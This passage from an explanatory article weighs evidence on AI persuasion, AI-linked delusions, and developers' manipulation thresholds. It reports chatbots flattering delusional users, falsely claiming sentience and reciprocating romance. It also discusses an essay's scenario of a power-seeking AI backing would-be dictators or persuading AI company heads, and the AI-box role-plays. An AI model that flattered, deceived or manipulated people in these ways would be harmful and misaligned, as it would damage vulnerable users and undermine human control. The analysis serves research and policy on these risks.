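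These figures come from software that looked for possible signs in messages. They don't count people whom ChatGPT made ill, and OpenAI warns that it had to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases. The estimate is 7 users in 10,000, so if the software wrongly flagged just 4 in 10,000, more than half of the flagged users would have no such emergency.

Even an accurate count of cases would not show how chatbots affect the risk of psychosis. Schizophrenia alone affects about 1 person in 300, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are psychotic, regardless of its effect on them. To estimate that effect, researchers would need to compare how often chatbot users and similar people who do not use them become ill.

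The 0.013 per cent that Bergson and colleagues report is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's figure is a share of ordinary users in a single week. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges with" OpenAI's, but the two measure different things, so we can learn little from both being small.

### What the conversations contain

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. They described 28 kinds of message and had another language model, Gemini, label every message. On a sample, Gemini's labels matched the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time.

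More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by this measure. In 37.5 per cent, the chatbot ascribed grand importance to the user or their ideas. It told one user, for example, that an insight could become valuable intellectual property. In 36.3 per cent, it restated what the user had said. Chatbots often did both together, repeating users' ideas in a way that made them sound more impressive.

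In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. All 19 users treated it as a person, and about half developed baseless scientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was far more likely to reciprocate within its next three messages.

Conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others, and for over 50 per cent longer after the chatbot had claimed to be sentient. These messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to prompt such messages and to keep talking.

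This is the most detailed evidence that the loop occurs in real conversations, but it comes from people selected because something had gone wrong. Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of ordinary users. A chatbot helping someone plan a kitchen also restates and praises their ideas. If it does so just as often, sycophancy alone cannot explain why these 19 people came to harm.

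### How chatbots respond to delusions

Researchers can test the second step of the loop by giving a chatbot delusional messages and rating its replies. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) did this with simulated users whose delusions grew over the conversation. Later in the conversation, the user withdraws from other people and treats the model as their only confidant. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, the models reinforced delusions to different degrees, but were especially likely to do so when the user expressed them subtly. This is worrying because a developing delusion may look like an ordinary question.

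Tests with single messages can miss delusions that build over a conversation. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) argues that each reply may look harmless while the whole conversation shows someone becoming ill. Its test therefore follows a developing delusion that involves the AI. This is closer to the real cases, in which many users came to believe that the chatbot was conscious.

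Newer models seem to do better. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations from 2026 in which GPT-4o performed particularly badly in long conversations, while GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. OpenAI reports that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 raised its score on difficult mental health conversations from 27 to 92 per cent. However, OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and used software to grade the results. When clinicians compared replies, they found 39 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, which is a substantial improvement but still leaves about 6 for every 10 from GPT-4o.

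All these tests measure what the chatbot writes, not how it affects the reader. If safer replies prevent delusions, the number of new cases should fall as people move to newer models. Nobody seems to have shown such a fall yet, and it would be hard to separate from the effect of growing awareness among doctors.

### A new risk or an old illness

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist who led the Danish study, predicted in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He now regards the 38 Danish patients as "the tip of the iceberg" and wants governments to regulate chatbots. Aarhus University quotes him as saying that chatbots have an inherent tendency to validate users' beliefs, and that this is dangerous for anyone who has or is developing a delusion. He acknowledges that a causal link is hard to prove.

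The opposing view is that people with psychosis have always built delusions from the technology around them. A patient described in a 1919 paper believed that a machine was influencing her through invisible wires, and later patients thought that radios or televisions were sending them messages. The Vanderbilt records give this view some support. Besides the 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, Bergson and colleagues found another 28 who had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot.

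Pierre has seen "a handful of cases" himself and takes both views seriously. He and his co-authors accept that some delusions may just reflect how common AI has become, and that press coverage could be part of a moral panic. But a chatbot, unlike a television, answers back, and in the woman's chat logs they saw one play an active part in forming her delusion.

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, reviewed 20 press reports for *The Lancet Psychiatry*. In tportal's *AI chatbotovi pod povećalom*, he says that chatbots can amplify delusions in vulnerable people, but that it is unclear whether they can cause psychosis in anyone else. Many researchers think this unlikely, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*. Morrin adds that people once had to look for confirmation of their beliefs in books or videos, whereas a chatbot supplies it immediately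 and in conversation.

It is hard to tell whether long chatbot conversations cause psychosis or result from it. Psychosis often begins with poor sleep, withdrawal from friends and a growing preoccupation with strange ideas, so someone may talk to a chatbot all night because they are already becoming ill. The conversations may then make them worse. It is also easy to call someone vulnerable afterwards, since almost anyone who becomes psychotic turns out to have had some risk factor, such as stress, drug use or a relative with mental illness.

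Researchers could separate these possibilities by following a large group of people from before they start using chatbots heavily and recording their sleep, drug use and earlier symptoms. If heavy users then became psychotic more often than similar people who used chatbots little, the case that chatbots contribute would be much stronger. The current evidence supports the narrower conclusion that chatbots can reinforce and elaborate some people's delusions. It doesn't show how many of those people would otherwise have stayed well.

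### Shared delusions and coercive groups

People can lead one another into delusions too. Psychiatrists have long described *folie à deux*, in which someone with a delusion passes it on to a person close to them. The two often live together and see few other people. Treatment traditionally begins by separating them, and the second person sometimes recovers without further treatment.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) applies this idea to a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis. When he sought help, he already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. His symptoms improved little over six weeks of treatment, during which he came to spend most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The comparison with shared delusion fits his isolation well, but it fits the direction of influence less well. In a shared delusion, the person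 who has the belief first is firmly convinced of it. A chatbot has no settled view to pass on and usually adopts the user's.

Coercive groups, such as some religious sects, want people to accept their doctrine. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who studied "thought reform" in 1950s China, considered control of communication its most basic feature. Such groups may also keep recruits busy and tired, surround them with believers, and make it hard to leave. Even so, most people resist. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church in Britain and found that more than nine in ten people who attended its residential workshops did not join.

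A chatbot cannot stop anyone from seeing their family, but some users isolate themselves, and a chatbot is available while everyone else is asleep. It can therefore unintentionally produce some of the same conditions. Lost sleep may matter as much as anything the chatbot writes, because severe sleep loss can by itself contribute to mania and psychosis.

Chandra and colleagues draw milder parallels with leaders whose subordinates never contradict them and teenage friends who keep validating each other's worries. Like chatbot users, these people hear too much agreement from someone they trust, which can happen without isolation or a doctrine.

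These cases look like ordinary social confirmation without the usual interruptions, rather than the result of a special mechanism. The chatbots offered agreement, praise, affection and apparent expertise, which also influence people when they come from other people. The effects seem to depend heavily on the user's state of mind, and there is no sign that any particular phrase produced them. Chatbots can provide much more of this confirmation than a flattering friend, who eventually goes to bed, changes the subject or becomes alarmed. The 19 users in the chat log study exchanged an average of more than 20,000 messages each with their chatbots.

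The constant contact may also explain why these beliefs lasted when the effects of the persuasion experiments mostly faded. A participant who talked to a chatbot about the state pension for 14 minutes then spent months hearing other things, while someone who returns to the same belief every night gives it no time to fade. This explanation would be less plausible if rested people with plenty of company and no history of mental illness developed delusions after a few short conversations, but no case described here fits that pattern.

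## Whether there is a limit to what words can make people do

The users who became delusional had talked to chatbots for days or weeks, and most of those whose histories we know had other risk factors. People who worry that superpersuasion has no limit think a future AI system might not need long conversations or vulnerable users. Their critics think there is a limit to what words can do, however intelligent the speaker. Nobody can settle this by experiment, because no such system exists and no ethics board would approve a test of whether it could talk people into ruining themselves.

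### Ten words

The economist Bryan Caplan said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that he was confident even the greatest intelligence in the universe could not "construct 10 words that will make me kill myself", because "words don't work that way". His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed. Wiblin thinks there is a more than 10 per cent chance that AI could go very badly, but his fears don't depend on persuasion.

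Caplan cannot have checked every possible message, since a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ ten-word strings. He seems to be relying on a general idea that people weigh what they hear against everything else they know and want. Short messages can still have large effects if they carry the right information. "There is a gas leak, leave the building now" would empty most offices. "Pay by Friday or I'll send your wife the photographs" might cost someone his savings, but the threat works because of the photographs.

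Some people count blackmail, bribery and deception as superpersuasion, while others use the word only for talk, so they can disagree without noticing that they mean different things. An AI system with money or secrets could clearly make people do things, just as a person could. It is much less clear what a system could achieve with only argument, charm and persistence.

Caplan's example is also extreme in four separate ways.

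| | Caplan's example | Easiest case for a persuader | What most experiments tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the act | His life | A signature or a few pence | Ratings, petitions and small gifts |
| Length of contact | Ten words | Months of daily conversation | One conversation of about ten minutes |
| Target | One named person | Anyone in a large crowd | The average of thousands of people |
| Chance to leave | He can stop listening | None | Volunteers who could stop |

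He could be right about himself and wrong about a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night. But a chatbot that can raise 21 pence for charity may still have no power over decisions that matter to people.

Longer contact with a chatbot can increase or reduce its influence. It seems to have made some users' delusions worse, but in the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people followed Claude less once they had noticed its wrong answers. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, took this as a sign that people may become desensitised to AI persuasion, but a user who never notices a chatbot's mistakes may come to trust it more.

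During the Korean War, Chinese captors lectured American prisoners for months and controlled their food and contact with home. Some prisoners signed false confessions, but only 21 of the more than 4,000 who survived refused to return to the United States. The captors found it much easier to make prisoners say things than believe them. This supports the sceptics, although the captors faced a language barrier and may not have been very good persuaders.

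### One person in a crowd

A persuader who needs only one person to agree, and doesn't mind which, has a much easier task. Suppose a thief wants any employee of a large museum group to leave a side door unlocked. A chatbot contacts the staff one by one, and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of agreeing. If their decisions are independent, then

*chance that at least one agrees = 1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ*

where n is the number of people contacted.

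| Employees contacted | Chance that at least one agrees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 500 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 86% |
| 3,000 | 99.8% |

A chatbot that can persuade only 2 people in 1,000 to open the door will almost certainly succeed if it contacts thousands of them. Human fraudsters already work this way, but each call takes up their time. The chatbot would need about 1,500 contacts for a 95 per cent chance of success. One that was one and a half times as persuasive, succeeding with 3 people in 1,000, would still need about 1,000. Being able to contact thousands of people therefore matters more here than being somewhat more persuasive.

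The thief is no longer nearly certain to succeed if employees warn one another. Suppose that 2 per cent of those contacted tell the security office, and that the first report ends the plot. Each contact is then ten times as likely to end the plot as to open the door, so the thief's chance of success is at most about 9 per cent, however many people work there. Having many people to approach helps a persuader only when failed attempts require few resources and nobody notices them. This arithmetic also doesn't apply to goals such as winning an election, which require many people to agree.

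### Whether people evolved to resist

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than most of us suppose. He bases this on how communication evolved. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them, and listeners would eventually do better by ignoring speech. People still listen to one another, so listening must usually have benefited them, and for that they needed some ability to tell good information from bad.

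Mercier calls this ability open vigilance. People compare a claim with what they already believe, judge the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. It is "open" because good reasons or a trusted source can lead people to accept a claim they would otherwise reject. The theory predicts that people who are too tired or distracted to check what they hear will fall back on their existing beliefs and become more stubborn, whereas most theories of brainwashing predict that they will become more gullible.

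Campaign advertisements hardly change anyone's vote. AI systems were most persuasive when they gave people facts, and when Costello and colleagues stopped one from using facts and arguments against conspiracy theories, much of its effect disappeared. These results suggest that the AI systems persuaded people by giving them something to evaluate.

In the contests by Hackenburg and colleagues, the people being persuaded hardly noticed when claims were inaccurate. A GPT-4o model that was free to lie could promote conspiracy theories about as effectively as it could refute them. Natural selection can only have prepared people for the kinds of deception their ancestors met. Someone who writes a stranger 300 careful words has made an effort, which is some evidence that they mean it, but an AI system can write as much with almost no effort. Similarly, reed warblers often throw out a cuckoo's egg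 but will feed a cuckoo chick several times their own size.

Evolution may have improved speakers as well as listeners. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a June 2026 essay discussed below, suggests that people are probably close to their best at persuasion because it, unlike mathematics, mattered for survival and reproduction. If so, AI should overtake people at mathematics long before persuasion. AI has beaten champion debaters, which counts against this prediction for typed conversation. But when the AI systems had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, the debaters matched them, so people may still be about as persuasive per word.

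### Whether history has produced extraordinary persuaders

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, thinks that persuasion may not allow for great skill. Skill has a low limit in tic-tac-toe, where two careful players always draw, but such a high one in chess that a few people can beat everyone else. If persuasion were like chess, some politicians should have risen to power repeatedly in different circumstances, but famous leaders usually did so only once or twice, perhaps because they were in the right place at the right time. He thinks that even in sales, once a seller is competent, finding the right customers and making many attempts matter most. He points out that hypnosis, an apparent exception, mostly works on people who want it to. The experiments on coercion also found no sign that hypnosis removes the ability to refuse.

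The blogger Scott Alexander argues that some leaders really were extraordinary. One of his examples is Adolf Hitler, who joined a party of 55 people and went on to rule Germany. The election results suggest that circumstances mattered more than Alexander allows. Hitler's party won 2.6 per cent of the vote in 1928 and 37.3 per cent in July 1932, after the Depression had put millions of people out of work. Hitler led the party in both elections, and his message had not changed much. Even in 1932, most voters chose other parties. But other extremists had the same opportunity and did less well, so his speaking ability may still have been necessary.

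Politics is a poor test of persuasive skill because leaders rarely get to start again from nothing in another country, which would help show whether they succeeded through skill or luck. If 10,000 ambitious people each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking power, one or two of them would probably succeed by luck, and their biographers would attribute their success to genius.

The expert contests gave each persuader repeated attempts with strangers, and persuaders within a group differed little in how well they did. This supports Gietelink Oldenziel's argument as it applies to human talent. It is much weaker evidence about what a machine could do, because people could perform similarly and still all be far from the limit. The AI systems did better on average than even the best human persuader.

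Alexander also argues that anyone who thinks a quantity stops at the most extreme value yet seen should have to prove it. An ancient Athenian might have thought that nothing could be much colder than a winter night in Athens. The example shows why observation alone is a bad guide to limits. But there is a lowest possible temperature, so the example doesn't show that persuasion has no limit.

### Improving on the best human persuaders

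Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers it absurd that people could be near the limit of persuasion. He starts with a system that imitates the best human persuaders, then adds abilities that people lack. It would notice every signal, have unlimited time to think and a vast store of knowledge, try out the conversation on simulated people, and never make an emotional mistake. He argues that each addition should help, so the result should be much more persuasive than any human. He does not claim to know how soon such a system will exist.

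AI systems already have knowledge and patience, which probably explain much of their current lead. Another large improvement would have to come mainly from trying out conversations in advance. The reward model in the levers study did a simple version of this, one reply at a time, with modest gains.

Planning a whole conversation would be harder. With 12 possible replies at each of six turns, there are about 3 million paths (12⁶), even if the simulated person has only one answer to each reply. A computer could search them all, but the quality of the plan would depend on the accuracy of the simulation. If the simulation predicted each answer correctly 80 per cent of the time, it would get all six right in only about 26 per cent of conversations. The system could plan again after each real answer, as a chess program does after each move. Unlike a chess program, though, it could not reliably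 measure its progress, because people may hide their doubts or change their minds the next day.

Better data might solve part of this problem. A commenter on *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expects a superpersuader to emerge once a large company trains AI on the reactions of real users, for example to sell products. By the commenter's standard, a superpersuader should be able to persuade a substantial fraction of people with less than $100 worth of computing. At the cost Chen and colleagues reported, $100 would pay for at least 27 conversations with one person, more than in any experiment described here. Meta's advertising model learned from real users and improved only modestly, but an advertisement cannot answer questions or try again.

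Even a perfect planner would be limited by the moves available to it. A strong chess program can beat a beginner after giving up its queen, but no program can win with only a king. Someone persuading by text can offer information, praise and company, but not a job or a place to live. Nobody knows how much a better planner could achieve with only those offers.

#### Combining many people's talents

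A related argument relies only on persuasion techniques that people already use. Salespeople, politicians and cult leaders each succeed with some people, and perhaps almost everyone is susceptible to somebody. If so, a system with all their talents could persuade most people, which no human can do.

How many people a system combining several persuaders could persuade depends on whether those persuaders succeed with the same people. Suppose there are ten, and each can persuade 10 per cent of the population. If they all persuade the same 10 per cent, combining them adds nothing. If each persuades a different 10 per cent, the combined system could persuade everyone, and if their successes are unrelated, it could persuade about 65 per cent. It would also have to choose the right approach for each person. If it had one attempt per person and chose at random, it would persuade 10 per cent in all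 three cases.

The available evidence suggests that AI systems gain little persuasive power from tailoring their arguments or choosing their own strategies. In the levers study, tailoring added little, and a free choice of strategies did worse than simply using facts. A free choice did best at getting petition signatures, but by only 2.5 points over the best single strategy. These findings support the sceptics on ordinary political persuasion. No experiment has tested an AI system with the talents of a cult leader, so the findings don't show what such a system could do. Much of a cult leader's influence may not come from words, because a cult also offers its members friends, status and somewhere to belong.

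### A slight advantage over the right people

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI system seeking power would not need to persuade everyone. It could choose a few ambitious people and help them take over a country, as dictators have done without an AI's help. If it backed several people, it could drop those who failed and wait for a crisis to help the rest. If it backed 20 people who each had a 5 per cent chance of success, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

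That figure assumes that the candidates' chances are independent, which they would not be. A stable economy or a strong court system could stop them all, and two candidates in the same country cannot both win. Their opponents might also have AI advisers. One commenter on the essay similarly argues that nobody would necessarily gain an advantage if AI made everyone more persuasive. A friend of the author had raised a version of this objection, that societies notice unusual attempts to gain power and resist them. The author replies that societies have often failed to do so in time.

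The other targets in the essay are the heads of large AI companies. Persuading one of them could give a system access to hundreds of millions of users and to software that runs almost everywhere. According to the essay, these people are likely to be easier to persuade than most, because they already believe that AI will turn out well. The petition experiments offer some support, since conversations increased signing mainly among people who already agreed with the cause. Executives also use AI systems at work, so a system could have months to earn their trust.

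However, there are very few such people, so the system can't count on finding someone persuadable in a large crowd. It would have to persuade a particular person to do something with serious consequences while colleagues and lawyers looked on. In the "AI-box" role-plays, Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk someone into releasing it, and he reported succeeding in three of five attempts. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what the results mean.

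The essay also treats "AI psychosis" as clear evidence that existing systems can "hack" people, though it accepts that those affected are probably more mentally ill than average. In the documented cases, the chatbots mostly elaborated on what users already believed, and nobody could have predicted what the users would do next. The cases do not show a system choosing a person and steering them towards a goal. To get an executive to approve a particular contract, an AI system would need far more control.

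### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, covered persuasion alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and models acting on their own. A model would reach "critical", the highest level for persuasion, if it could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief that goes against their own interests. This is close to unlimited persuasion, and no model tested so far is anywhere near it.

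The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the tracked categories to three and left out persuasion, which the company considered outside the framework's definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would instead deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem but did not think this excused the company from tracking it.

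In May 2026, OpenAI again listed persuasion as a formal risk, now under the name "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference and coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The category appears in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company sets three levels of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and prefers to monitor how people use a model after release rather than test its persuasiveness beforehand.

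A good argument for monitoring is that the harm from persuasion depends heavily on how many people a campaign reaches, which a laboratory test can't measure. But monitoring finds a campaign only after it has begun, and it is better at spotting thousands of similar messages than a long conversation with one important person.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current version, published in April, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably result in severe additional harm. Before releasing such a model widely, the company would have to make a detailed case that it was safe enough. The company recommends only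 moderate security against theft of the model, partly because manipulation does harm slowly and society can defend itself.

This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's old "critical" level, which required a model to be able to persuade almost anyone. Google DeepMind also measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. A system no more persuasive than a human fraudster might therefore qualify if it could deceive enough people at once. But the company gives no figure for a "substantial" change and describes the threshold as exploratory, so outsiders cannot easily tell when a model has crossed it.

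Google DeepMind has assessed Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation, drawing on the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that success in one area did not predict success in another. A model that is bad at changing people's views on food supplements may still be good at influencing their investments, and a single score for persuasiveness would hide this difference. Google DeepMind is also considering how to test manipulation of deeply held personal beliefs ethically, and plans to study the role of sound, video and AI agents. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation among the abilities the company assesses, alongside cyberattacks and weapons.

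These frameworks deal with what a persuasive model might do, but not with who should be allowed to use one. Clark sees a risk in letting the market decide, because advertising may become far more effective, and in restricting the models to governments, because authoritarian regimes could use them to stay in power.
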